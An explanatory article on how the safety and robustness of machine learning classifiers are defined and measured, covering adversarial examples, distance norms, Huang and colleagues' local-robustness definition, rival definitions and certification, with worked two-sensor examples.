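# Safety and Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Classifiers: The Competing Definitions and How They Are Measured

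## Classifiers, small input changes and the need for a definition of safety

A classifier is a function that gives each input one label from a finite set. It may label a photograph "pedestrian", an email "spam" or a medical scan "malignant". Most classifiers in use today are built by machine learning rather than from rules written by hand. Developers choose a general form of function with many adjustable numbers, then train it by running an algorithm that tunes those numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples. For images, the usual form is a deep neural network, a chain of layers in which each layer does simple arithmetic on the output of the previous one.

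Once a classifier controls part of a car or sorts medical scans, people ask whether it is safe and whether they can trust it. Safety engineers, regulators, philosophers and computer scientists who prove theorems about neural networks mean different things by these words.

Some failures are easy to foresee. For example, a network trained only on cats and dogs cannot label a fish correctly, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes in an introductory brief. The failures that prompted the technical definitions are odder, because the input looks to a person just like one that the classifier labels correctly.

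### Scores, margins and distances

Most classifiers compute a score for each possible label and output the label with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the top two scores. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the top two scores tie, and the predicted label changes when an input crosses it.

A classifier small enough to check by hand has all of these parts. Suppose two sensors return readings x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and the possible labels are "pedestrian" and "clear road". The score for "pedestrian" is 3x₁ + 4x₂, and the score for "clear road" is always 2.8. When both readings are 0.5, the scores are 3.5 and 2.8, so the label is "pedestrian" and the margin is 0.7. The decision boundary is the straight line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 2.8. This classifier is linear because its scores are weighted sums of the inputs plus constants. A neural network's boundary bends, often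 in thousands of places, and is much harder to read off a formula.

The margin is in units of score, which makes it a poor guide to how far an input lies from the boundary. Multiply both scores by ten and the margin grows from 0.7 to 7, yet the boundary stays exactly where it was. To say that a change to an input is small, one needs a way of measuring the change itself, and mathematicians call such a measure a norm. Two norms dominate the literature on classifiers:

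- L∞ takes the largest change to any single input value.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square the changes, add them up, take the root.

If the readings move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.53, 0.46), the changes are 0.03 and −0.04. The L∞ size is 0.04 and the L2 size is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05.

The norms give nearly the same size for a change to two inputs, but they can give very different sizes for a change to an image. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, brightening all 784 pixels by 0.05 has an L∞ size of 0.05 but an L2 size of 1.4. Turning one pixel from black to white has size 1 under both norms, so it is by far the larger change under L∞ but the smaller one under L2.

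The neighbourhood of an input is the set of all inputs within a stated distance of it, called the radius ε. If an input consists of two readings, its L∞ neighbourhood is a square and its L2 neighbourhood is a disc. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) uses an L∞ neighbourhood of radius 0.1, which contains every image in which each pixel differs from the original by at most 0.1.

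Lowering both values of the reading (0.5, 0.5) by t reduces the "pedestrian" score by 7t, so the margin of 0.7 disappears at t = 0.1, which is the L∞ distance to the boundary. At (0.39, 0.39), the "pedestrian" score is 2.73 and the "clear road" score is 2.8, so the label changes to "clear road". The L2 distance to the boundary is 0.7 / √(3² + 4²) = 0.14.

### How adversarial examples came to light

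People were deliberately fooling classifiers before deep learning. In *Wild Patterns*, their history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace these attacks to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get a spam message past a linear filter and leave it readable. Many researchers then hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files had succeeded on only 0.025% of the files. This figure was misleading because, as Biggio and Roli point out, the attack suited linear classifiers, so its failure was little evidence of how an attack designed for a nonlinear one would perform.

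Biggio, Corona and colleagues soon developed such an attack in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017), the online copy of a paper from 2013. It uses the gradient, the direction in which a score changes fastest as the input changes, to take small steps that lower the score for "malicious" while keeping the input within a set distance of where it began. On handwritten digits, the attack altered a "3" so that the classifier labelled it "7", although the picture barely resembled a 7. On PDF files, where an attacker can easily add content but not remove it, five to ten added keywords were enough to get almost every malicious file past a linear detector. An attacker without access to the detector's inner workings did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files. Neural networks resisted the plain version of the attack, because their scores are almost flat far from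 the boundary and the gradient gives no direction there. The attack succeeded against them much more often with an added term that favoured changes making the file look more like legitimate ones.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same problem while studying what image networks learn, rather than security. For a given picture and a chosen wrong label, they searched for the smallest change, in the L2 norm, that would produce that label. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group expected the background or the shape of the object to change, but the changes they found were invisible. For every network they studied and every picture they tried, they could produce a near-copy that the network misclassified. Varied photographs, each altered by an average of 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, were all classified as "ostrich".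 They named these near-copies adversarial examples. The term now usually means an input close to a correctly classified one that the classifier labels differently although a human would not. The name is kept for historical reasons, and an adversarial example need not involve an adversary.

Random noise reduces accuracy much less than adversarial changes do, even when the noise is much larger. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, which left them hardly readable, and the network still classified about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation near 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Changes made for one network also caused errors in another. The researchers trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the data and tested the second on adversarial examples made for the first. Its error rose to 5.9%, compared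 with 2.4% for noise of the same size. When they enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error was 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers have the same problem, so the depth of the networks alone cannot explain it. Many tiny changes add up to a large one when they all push the score the same way. For a linear score with 784 inputs, each with a weight of 1 or −1, shifting every input by 0.01 in the unfavourable direction moves the score by 7.84. Shifts in random directions almost never line up like this. Most of them cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.28.

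People who wanted to use classifiers in cars and clinics still had reason to worry. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) collects several examples. An imperceptible change switches the diagnosis of a tumour between "benign" and "malignant". One altered pixel makes a network confuse a green traffic light with a red one. Two misspelt words reverse the reading of a medical record, and added rain makes a driving controller turn left when it should turn right.

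Researchers constructed these cases rather than taking them from accident reports. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on provably stable networks, describes adversarial changes as easy to compute but rare by chance. That rarity does little to protect a spam filter, whose operator faces real opponents. A carmaker may face few, but rain and misspellings can alter inputs without any opponent. The discovery also made test scores weaker evidence of quality, because a network could score very well on its test images and still misclassify images almost identical to each of them.

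### The missing specification

The established way to address this kind of doubt about ordinary software is to write down what the program must do and check the program against it. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defines a formal specification as a precise, mathematical statement of what the system is supposed to do. For a sorting program, the specification is that the output contains the same items as the input, in ascending order. A specification typically has a precondition, which describes the permitted inputs, and a postcondition, which describes what must then be true of the output.

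A pedestrian detector should output the label "pedestrian" exactly when the image shows a pedestrian, but we have no mathematical definition of an image that shows a pedestrian. According to *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020), a formula would have to cover, among other things, distance, orientation, partial concealment behind other objects, and the natural variety of human shapes and poses. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, makes the same point about telling dogs from cats, and adds that if we could write the definition down, we probably would not need the network.

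ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, is based on the assumption that engineers can fully specify each component and check each stage of the design against its specification. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, argue that machine learning breaks this assumption, because a training set is a necessarily incomplete collection of examples and cannot replace a specification. They think partial specifications are still possible. For instance, a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, and a developer can use that fact to reject some false detections. This check is sensible, but it would not reject a shorter object, such as a postbox, that the classifier mistook for a pedestrian.

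Human judgement fills the gap. In their survey, Huang and colleagues posit a "human decision oracle", a function that returns the label a competent person would give, and count any disagreement between classifier and oracle as an error. For the tumour, the oracle is a medical expert. Nobody can consult the oracle often enough, because even a small neighbourhood of an image contains more variants than a person could look at. Researchers therefore usually approximate it by assuming that inputs within a very small radius of each other, measured by a chosen norm, have the same true label. This assumption makes proof possible, but its accuracy depends on how well numerical distance matches what people see.

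Researchers can also measure the human judgement that serves as the oracle. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, had about 2,000 people look for cars in images altered in eight ways, including frost, blur and changes of brightness. They used the answers to estimate how much an image can be altered before people's performance suffers. For frost, they require that a classifier's accuracy not fall as long as the visual change is at most 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, a limit far above imperceptible change. ResNet50, a standard image network, failed on some altered pictures in which people easily saw the car. The thresholds apply only to one task and a fixed list of alterations, and a new task requires new participants.

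### Verification, testing, attack and two kinds of certification

Verification proves that a stated property holds for a model or finds an input that violates it. Testing runs the model on many chosen inputs and can expose failures, but it does not prove that none remain. An attack searches for an input that makes the model fail, and an unsuccessful search, as with the PDF detector, may only mean that the attack was weak.

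For the two-sensor classifier, verification takes one line of arithmetic. If neither reading changes by more than 0.09, the margin falls by at most 7 × 0.09 = 0.63. This is less than 0.7, so every input in that neighbourhood keeps the label "pedestrian".

The radius 0.09 is then a robustness certificate, a distance within which a model's label provably does not change. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. The certificate would be the same if the sensors returned (0.5, 0.5) on an empty road. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, go further and warn of "security theater". They observe that an input an attacker has already altered can have its own certificate, and that a useless classifier that gives every input the same label will have one everywhere.

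Regulatory certification is an authority's approval of a product before use. The manufacturer has to satisfy a body such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency that the whole product meets its requirements, which for a car or an aircraft cover far more than whether one component's labels are stable. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes that Articles 9 and 15 of the European Union's AI Act require technical documentation for high-risk systems but don't specify what form the evidence must take. A developer might well include robustness certificates in that documentation, but they would not amount to regulatory approval.

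Researchers gave the everyday words "safety" and "trustworthiness" narrow technical meanings. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) defined a classifier's decision as safe if its label stays the same throughout a small region around the input. A later survey equated trustworthiness with certification plus explanation. These definitions now compete with the older, wider meanings of both words in engineering, law and philosophy.

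## Safety as an unchanged label within a small region

*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang et al., online 2016, conference 2017) starts with a single input x, such as a photograph that a network labels "automobile". It defines a region η (eta) around x that contains x and all the altered versions of it that matter to the user. The region is often a neighbourhood of fixed radius, but the definition allows other shapes.

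Their Assumption 1 is that a human observer would consider everything in the region η close enough to x that it should have the same label. They concede that such a region is "difficult, if not impossible, to define precisely", so the user has to estimate how far it extends.

Under Definition 1, which they call general safety, a network N is safe for an input x and a region η if it gives every input y in η the same label as x, written N(y) = N(x).

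The published version is slightly more general, because η may lie in any layer of the network. Each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list, whose entries are called activations. The safety check can then cover a region around the activations of a hidden layer, meaning any layer between input and output, and test whether everything in that region leads to the same final label. The reason for doing this is a common view that deeper layers gradually discard irrelevant detail, so distance there may reflect difference in meaning better than distance between pixels does. But Assumption 1 is harder to interpret in a hidden layer, since nobody can look at a list of activations and see a car in it. Some lists do not correspond to any image. A label change in a hidden layer therefore shows that the network is unsafe at the original photograph only if some image in the input region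 produces it.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier takes two readings, x₁ and x₂, and computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.4. It outputs class 1 if the score is positive and class 0 otherwise. At (0.6, 0.5) the score is 1.2 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.3, so the label is class 1.

Under the L∞ norm, the most damaging change of size t lowers x₁ by t and raises x₂ by t, which reduces the score by 3t. The label is therefore safe for changes below 0.3/3 = 0.1. Under the L2 norm, the most damaging change of size t reduces the score by √(2² + 1²) × t = √5 × t, so the label is safe for changes below 0.3/√5 ≈ 0.134.

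Whether a decision is safe depends on the region considered. With a radius of 0.12, this decision is safe under L2 but unsafe under L∞, because the L∞ neighbourhood contains the point (0.48, 0.62), where the score is −0.06 and the label changes.

### Manipulations and the two theorems

For a linear classifier, one line of algebra can establish whether the label stays the same at all of the infinitely many points in the region. There is no such shortcut for a deep network, and the region contains too many images to check one by one. Even if each of the 784 pixels in a small picture of a digit can only stay the same or move one brightness level up or down, the region contains 3⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10³⁷⁴.

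Huang and colleagues therefore explore the region in steps, which they call manipulations. A manipulation is a rule that turns one point into another, and they intend it to model effects such as scratches, a bad camera angle or the weather. The user chooses the set of manipulations, written Δ, and could include changes of lighting if those matter for the task. The manipulations in their software are simpler, and each one raises or lowers some of a point's values by a fixed amount.

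The search starts at x and applies one manipulation after another until the next step would leave η. Huang and colleagues call such a chain a ladder. Under their Definition 5, the network is safe for x with respect to η and Δ if the label never changes from one rung to the next on any ladder. The set of ladders has to meet two conditions:

- It must be complete, which means that whenever a manipulation is available at some rung, some ladder takes it.
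- It must be covering. Each step spans a box with the start and the end of the step at opposite corners, and together the boxes must leave no part of η uncovered.

General safety implies safety with respect to any set of manipulations (Theorem 1), because a ladder inside η cannot reach a differently labelled point if η contains none.

Theorem 2 is the converse, and it holds only if the manipulations are minimal. A manipulation is minimal if it cannot be split into two smaller ones that meet at a point whose label differs from the labels at both ends. Without this condition, the search could miss a change of label inside a box, even if the boxes cover all of η, because it checks labels only at the two ends of each step.

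In the two-reading classifier, a larger step can miss a change of label. If both readings fall by 0.2, as might happen when the light dims, (0.6, 0.5) becomes (0.4, 0.3), where the score is 0.1 and the label is still class 1. If the same change is made in two stages, lowering x₁ first gives (0.4, 0.5), where the score is −0.1 and the label is class 0. Lowering x₂ then restores class 1. The single step skips the class 0 point, so it is not minimal.

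Huang and colleagues show the same effect in a small network that classifies points as above or below a curve. Around the point (3.59, 1.11), they drew a square extending one unit in each direction and used eight manipulations that lead to its corners and the midpoints of its sides. The label was the same at all eight points, so the decision was safe under Definition 5. It was unsafe under Definition 1 because the label changed elsewhere in the square. They found a change when they applied a finer set of manipulations in the first hidden layer.

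They acknowledge that computing minimal manipulations is impractical. The smallest possible change to a pixel in a digital image is one brightness level, but a search in steps of that size would again have to cover 10³⁷⁴ images. In practice, therefore, a verdict of "safe" is usually weaker under Definition 5 than under Definition 1. A verdict of "unsafe" in the input layer is equally strong under both, because one differently labelled point inside η is enough to prove it.

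Hoseinpour Dehkordi, Alizadeh and Movaghar (2020), in *Meet MASKS*, restate the definition but add the manipulated images as a second set of inputs alongside the neighbourhood. They call a classifier safe at x if the label is the same throughout both sets. Their version therefore includes a photograph taken from another angle, which may differ from the original in nearly every pixel and so lie far outside any small neighbourhood. Huang and colleagues use manipulations only to search the neighbourhood η, so an image outside η does not affect whether the classifier counts as safe at x.

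### The case for the definition

Under this definition, once the network, the input and the region are fixed, a decision is either safe or unsafe, and determining which requires no further human judgement. The definition replaces the specification that image classifiers lack with a smaller one that people can write down.

Local robustness also applies to a single decision. A test accuracy of 99% is an average over many images and gives a doctor little information about the scan on the screen. A verifier can try to prove local robustness for the decision on that scan without more labelled data.

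When the property fails, there is a concrete counterexample, such as (0.48, 0.62) in the example above. Huang and colleagues suggest showing such inputs to human testers or using them to train the network further. Showing them to people also tests Assumption 1. If the testers agree with the network that the altered picture now shows something else, the region was too large and the network made no mistake there.

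### What the definition leaves out

Huang and colleagues contrast safety at a point with two measures that weight inputs by how often they occur. One is risk, the probability that a classifier mislabels an input. The other is the average distance from an input to the nearest one that the classifier labels differently. Safety at a point ignores frequency, so one differently labelled image among 10³⁷⁴ makes the decision unsafe, even if no camera will ever record that image. This strict standard suits a spam filter, which attackers try to fool, better than a car's classifier that only has to cope with rain.

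The definition compares the network's label at y with the network's label at x, so it also does not require the original label to be correct. The human label appears only in Assumption 1, where it justifies the choice of region.

A safe decision at x gives every altered version of x in the region η the same label. If a human would also give all of η a single label, then the network is right or wrong throughout η, depending on whether it is right at x.

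The later survey by Huang and colleagues (2018, revised 2020) defines error and stability separately. Definition 6 counts any disagreement between the network and the human oracle as an error. Definition 7 is the usual definition of an adversarial example, with a distance limit d and the condition that the network and the human agree on the original input x. Definition 8, adapted from the earlier paper, defines local robustness without reference to the oracle and requires only that all inputs in η have the same label.

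The same decision can be safe under one of the three definitions and unsafe under another. In the first three cases below, a human would give every point in η the same label.

| Case | Error (Definition 6) | Adversarial example (Definition 7) | Locally robust (Definition 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at x, one label throughout η | No | No | Yes |
| Right at x, different label somewhere in η | Yes, at that point | Yes | No |
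| Wrong at x, one label throughout η | Yes, everywhere in η | No | Yes |
| Right at x, label changes exactly where a human's would | No | No | No |

A network that gives every point in the region the same wrong label satisfies Definition 8. It also has no adversarial examples there, because Definition 7 applies only when the original label is correct. A network fails Definition 8 if it correctly changes its label where the true class changes within the region. Assumption 1 is meant to rule out such changes of class, but whether it does so in practice is disputed.

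The formula printed for Definition 8 has its quantifiers in the wrong order. It requires that every input in η have some label whose score is at least as high as all the others, which is true of any classifier. The explanation under the formula states the intended requirement, that the same label have the top score at every input in η. The two-reading classifier shows the difference. For an L∞ radius of 0.2 around (0.6, 0.5), class 1 has the top score at the centre and class 0 has it at (0.4, 0.5), so the classifier satisfies the printed formula but lacks the intended property.

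The survey also defines a targeted form of robustness, in which the network must not assign one particular label to any input in η. A carmaker might tolerate a network that confuses a stop sign with "no entry" but insist that no small change make the network read it as "speed limit 80". For testing, the survey does take correctness into account, accepting a test input only if it lies within a distance d of an input with a correct label.

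### The classifier that always answers "cat"

The hardest case for the definition is the useless classifier that Cullen and colleagues mention, which gives every input the same label. Its label never changes, so it is safe at every input, for every region and every set of manipulations. On a test set with ten equally common animals, a classifier that always answers "cat" would be safe at every input but correct on only 10% of them.

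A classifier that gives every input the same label is also the only kind that is safe everywhere for a fixed radius. Suppose the possible inputs are all pairs of readings between 0 and 1, and a classifier is safe at every one of them for the same radius ε. Any input can be reached from any other through a series of possible inputs, in steps no longer than ε. Each step ends inside the neighbourhood of the point where it began, so the label cannot change, and the two inputs must have the same label. The same argument applies to images with continuous pixel values.

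Any classifier that tells two things apart must therefore make some unsafe decisions at any fixed radius, so it cannot be "safe on all inputs" at one radius. For example, the two-reading classifier has a score of only 0.02 at (0.46, 0.5), so its label there is safe only for L∞ changes below about 0.007. The definition from Huang and colleagues avoids this problem because it attaches a region to each input separately, and Assumption 1 requires that region to shrink near a real border between two classes.

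Defenders of the definition can reply that safety is a requirement alongside accuracy, not a substitute for it. The survey by Huang and colleagues describes robustness to small changes as an important "low-level requirement" for certification, one of the requirements a manufacturer would have to satisfy. In the 2017 paper, the network for handwritten digits already had an accuracy above 99% before anyone checked its safety. Ordinary software verification is similar. A safety property states that something bad never happens, which is usually true of a program that does nothing, so engineers add other requirements to make sure the program does its job.

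This reply handles the constant classifier, because that classifier is inaccurate. It is less convincing for a single decision, where the definition is supposed to be most useful. A doctor may know that a network is right on 99% of scans and that its decision on this scan is safe, but still be unable to tell whether the decision is right, because a wrong decision can also be safe. Some rival definitions avoid this problem by comparing each label in the region with the true label.

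### An earlier meaning of "safe"

Earlier work on verifying neural networks defined safety differently. Pulina and Tacchella (2010), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, call a network safe if its output stays between two fixed limits for every possible input. They had in mind limits such as the reach of an industrial robot or the minimum and maximum dose of a drug.

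Their test case was a network that predicts where a robot arm will end up, along one axis, from the angles of its six joints. They regarded positions between −0.35 and 0.35 metres as safe, and all 141 training examples lay in that range. The network's typical error was 0.024 metres, which they considered very satisfactory, but good average accuracy did not guarantee safety in this sense either. They could prove only that the predictions stay between −0.575 and 0.575 metres, and they found inputs that break limits of ±0.55. Their method checks an approximation of the network, and some inputs break the limits in the approximation but not in the network itself. When they added these false alarms to the training data and retrained, the provable range shrank to ±0.45.

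The 2010 paper does not define stability under small input changes. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018), a survey that Pulina and Tacchella co-wrote, reports that the pair's 2012 paper extended the work to further conditions, "including local invariance and global sensitivity". This suggests that their original notion of safety concerned bounds on the output, and that they later added separate conditions on local behaviour and sensitivity.

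Later writers have blurred the distinction. Hoseinpour Dehkordi and colleagues credit Pulina and Tacchella with defining safety as consistent classification under minor changes to the input. The 2010 paper contains no such definition, and its network outputs a position in metres rather than a class. Huang and colleagues describe the older notion accurately, as a requirement that inputs from one region lead to outputs in another. Urban's lecture slides, *Static Analysis for Machine Learning*, treat safety and stability as separate properties. Stability there means that small changes to the input do not affect the prediction, which is the property Huang and colleagues defined as safety.

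The two notions are easy to confuse because they have the same logical form. Leofante and colleagues classify both as invariance, which means that if the input meets a stated precondition, the output meets a stated postcondition. For Pulina and Tacchella, the precondition is that the input lies in the permitted range, and the postcondition is that the output lies between l and h. For Huang and colleagues, the precondition is that the input lies in η, and the postcondition is that the label equals the label at x. The important difference is where the postcondition comes from. An engineer who knows where the robot arm may move chooses l and h, whereas the label at x is whatever the network outputs there.

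## Rival formal definitions of robustness

Huang and colleagues require every input in the region to have the same label as x. Other researchers compare labels against a different standard, limit something other than the label, extend the requirement to all inputs at once, or require it for most changes instead of every change. Researchers call all of these properties "robustness", so a classifier can be robust at radius 0.1 under one definition but not under another.

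### Which label counts as right

When an attacker changes an input x into a nearby input x′, whether the attack succeeds depends on which label the classifier should give x′. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) found three choices for this label in the literature. They write h for the classifier and c for the function that returns the true label.

- Under the prediction-change definition, the attack succeeds if h(x′) ≠ h(x), meaning that the classifier has changed its own answer.
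- Under the corrupted-instance definition, it succeeds if h(x′) ≠ c(x). Here x′ is a damaged copy of x, and the classifier should still recover the true label of the original.
- Under the error-region definition, it succeeds if h(x′) ≠ c(x′), meaning that the classifier is wrong about x′ itself.

A classifier is robust at x in one of these senses if no x′ within the radius is a successful attack in that sense. Safety, as Huang and colleagues define it, is robustness to prediction change.

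Two assumptions make the definitions agree. If the classifier labels x correctly, then h(x) = c(x), and the prediction-change and corrupted-instance conditions are the same. If every input within the radius has the same true label as x, then c(x′) = c(x), and the corrupted-instance and error-region conditions are the same. Diochnos and colleagues accept both assumptions for photographs that the network labels correctly and whose altered versions look the same to people, but they stress that neither assumption holds in general.

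The two-reading classifier shows how the definitions can disagree when an assumption fails. It outputs class 1 when 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.4 is positive, which holds for every input within an L∞ distance of 0.09 from (0.6, 0.5). It is therefore robust to prediction change there, whatever the true label is. If the true label is class 0 throughout that neighbourhood, the classifier fails both of the definitions that mention the true label, because it is wrong at the centre before any attack.

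Suppose instead that the true label is class 1 when the first reading, x₁, is above 0.55 and class 0 otherwise. The classifier labels (0.6, 0.5) correctly and its prediction does not change within the radius, so it satisfies the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. It fails the error-region definition because it also predicts class 1 at (0.52, 0.5), where the true label is class 0.

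The definitions give the opposite results for a perfect classifier. If the true boundary coincides with the classifier's and the radius is 0.12, the classifier correctly switches to class 0 at (0.48, 0.62). The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions count this as a successful attack, even though the classifier is never wrong. Under the error-region definition, no attack on a perfect classifier can succeed at any radius. Diochnos and colleagues use the error-region definition by default. They also mention a stricter hybrid from Suggala and colleagues, under which an attack succeeds only if the new label differs from both c(x) and c(x′).

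The definitions can also give very different amounts of robustness. Diochnos and colleagues studied the classification of random bit strings. The true rule is "class 1 if certain bits are all 1", and a learning algorithm has to find which bits those are. They measured robustness as the average number of bits an attacker has to flip. Under the prediction-change definition, a learned rule that lists k bits has a robustness of k/2 + 2⁻ᵏ. Under the error-region definition, an imperfect learned rule has a robustness of at most one more than the number of bits listed in the learned rule or the true rule, whichever is smaller.

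For example, let the true rule list 2 bits and the learned rule list those 2 and 18 others. The learned rule outputs class 0 for almost every string, and changing that output takes about 10 flips on average. But at most two flips are enough to make the true label class 1, and the learned rule will almost always still output class 0. It is robust to prediction change because its output usually stays the same even when the true label changes. A textbook algorithm called FIND-S learns overlong rules of this kind for many targets.

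For the same random strings, they proved a limit on the robustness of every imperfect classifier under the error-region definition. If a classifier mislabels 1% of strings of 10,000 bits, an attacker who can flip about 117 bits per string can raise the error to 50%. The proof assumes uniformly random inputs, and images are not uniformly random.

The error-region definition is the hardest to apply because it requires the true label of every altered input, and image classifiers have no specification that gives those labels. The corrupted-instance definition requires only the true label of the original input, which a labelled test set supplies. The prediction-change definition requires no true labels.

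A certificate for a new input therefore shows that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues write that certifying correctness would require knowing the true label when the classifier is used, and that "no current paradigm comes close".

Robust accuracy measures stability and correctness together on a labelled test set. Brau and colleagues define it as the probability that the classifier labels an input correctly and is locally robust there at a fixed radius. Both conditions hold exactly when every x′ within the radius gets the correct label c(x), so robust accuracy is one minus the risk of a corrupted-instance attack. On the test set with ten animals, the classifier that always answers "cat" has a robust accuracy of 10%. Like ordinary accuracy, robust accuracy is an average, so it doesn't show whether a particular input meets both conditions.

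### What has to stay the same

A function called softmax usually turns a network's scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. A definition of robustness can limit how far these numbers move instead of fixing the label. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, compared four definitions. Each places a condition on every x′ within a distance ε of x:

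- Standard robustness: the outputs at x′ differ from the outputs at x by at most a fixed amount δ.
- Lipschitz robustness: the outputs differ by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for a fixed number L.
- Classification robustness: the true class of x has the highest score at x′.
- Strong classification robustness: the true class of x has a probability above a fixed threshold η at x′.

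Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = εL, because x and x′ are never more than ε apart. The converse fails because standard robustness allows the outputs to jump by δ over an arbitrarily short distance, which no fixed L allows.

Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if η is above one half, because no other class can have a higher probability. It doesn't if η = 0.4, because the true class could have a probability of 0.41 and a wrong class 0.59.

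The definitions that limit the outputs do not imply those that concern the true class, or vice versa. Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with an image of a digit that a network classifies as a 7 with a probability of 51%. If a small change to the image lowers that probability to 49%, the label becomes 9, and classification robustness fails although the output has hardly changed. If another small change raises the probability from 51% to 91%, the label stays the same and classification robustness holds, but standard robustness fails for any modest δ.

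They regard the jump to 91% as a fault and the drop to 49% as harmless. That is reasonable if people use the probability, for instance to decide when to call a human. It is less convincing for a car that brakes whenever the label is "pedestrian", because only the drop to 49% would change whether it brakes.

The two-reading classifier also meets one definition of robustness but fails another. Under the L∞ norm, its score is Lipschitz robust with L = 3 at every input, but at (0.46, 0.5), changing each reading by 0.01 can flip the label.

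Casadio and colleagues advise against both definitions based on the true class, because they can be inconsistent when a data set contains borderline images. If two images with different true labels are less than 2ε apart, the point halfway between them lies in both neighbourhoods, and classification robustness at both images would require the classifier to give that point two labels. They still find classification robustness the easiest of the four to interpret, because its only parameter is ε. L relates a distance between images to a distance between outputs, and it is unclear what that ratio should be.

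Their experiments used networks with one hidden layer of 30 neurons to sort pictures of clothing or German traffic signs into ten classes. A verifier checked 200 test images from each set at an L∞ radius of 0.1. After ordinary training, classification robustness held for 1.5% of the clothing images and 0.5% of the signs. Training for Lipschitz robustness raised these shares to 34% and 4.5%. It also raised the share with standard robustness from 0.5% to 100% for clothing and from zero to 97% for signs.

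None of the networks was Lipschitz robust at any image, including those trained for it. This is partly because the settings made Lipschitz robustness stricter than standard robustness. With L = 10 and a radius of 0.1, it allowed the outputs to move by at most 1, while standard robustness allowed up to 10. The percentages date from 2021 and don't show how current networks would perform. The implications between the definitions are logical, so they hold for any network.

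### One input or every input

The definitions so far apply to one input at a time. A buyer would prefer a guarantee for the whole network. But if a classifier is locally robust at every input for one fixed radius, it must give all inputs the same label, by the earlier argument with short steps.

Allowing each input its own radius does not help if the input space is connected, meaning that a continuous path joins any two inputs. Any path between two inputs with different labels contains a point where the label switches. Inputs with a different label lie arbitrarily close to that point, so it has no positive radius. For the two-reading classifier, (0.45, 0.5) is such a point. Its score is zero and its label is class 0, but the slightest increase in x₁ changes the label to class 1.

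Some verifiers avoid the problem by splitting up the input space. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci et al., 2024) describes two that divide the inputs by categorical features, such as yes-or-no answers, and compare inputs only within the same part. The label can then differ between parts but must still be constant within each one, so the approach is useless for images, where every input value is continuous.

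*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) lets the classifier abstain by adding an extra output, ⊥, for "no label". A classifier is globally robust at ε if, for any two inputs within ε of each other, it gives both the same label or abstains on at least one. Regions with different labels are therefore separated by a strip at least ε wide in which the classifier abstains.

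Such a network uses a bound on how fast its scores can change as the input changes. It abstains unless its top score leads by enough that no other class could overtake it within a distance of ε/2. Half the radius is enough because two inputs with different labels lie on opposite sides of the decision boundary, each more than ε/2 from it, so they are more than ε apart.

For the two-reading classifier and ε = 0.1, the score can change by at most 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 within half the radius. The classifier therefore abstains whenever its score lies between −0.15 and 0.15. It keeps its label at (0.6, 0.5), where the score is 0.3, and abstains at (0.46, 0.5), where the score is 0.02. If both readings can take any value from 0 to 1, it abstains on 15% of all possible inputs.

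How much abstaining reduces the network's usefulness depends on how often real inputs fall in the strip. Leino and colleagues write that the network would ideally abstain only on inputs unlike any real data. A network that always abstains is also globally robust, so this definition, like local robustness, needs a separate accuracy requirement. On handwritten digits, their network correctly labeled 63% of the images without abstaining at an L2 radius of 1.58, which is about the size of the change from brightening every pixel by 0.056. This was better than any earlier result.

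Athavale and colleagues proposed a different fix in 2024, based on the network's confidence, which is its highest softmax probability. If the confidence at x is above a threshold κ, the classifier must give every input within ε of x the same label as x. The label may still change near a boundary, as it must in any useful classifier, but only where confidence is κ or lower.

The definition was checked on four networks of up to 50 neurons, trained on records of people such as loan applicants and law students. The loan network had counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and was proved robust above 0.75. The other three were robust at every threshold above 0.5.

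The same formula expresses fairness if "close" is defined differently. Two people count as close if they differ in a sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity, and hardly at all in anything else. For a network trained on COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants and reoffending, a difference in ethnicity could change the label even at a confidence of 0.99. The researchers could prove fairness only at a threshold of 0.999, so the proof covers only defendants about whom the network is almost certain.

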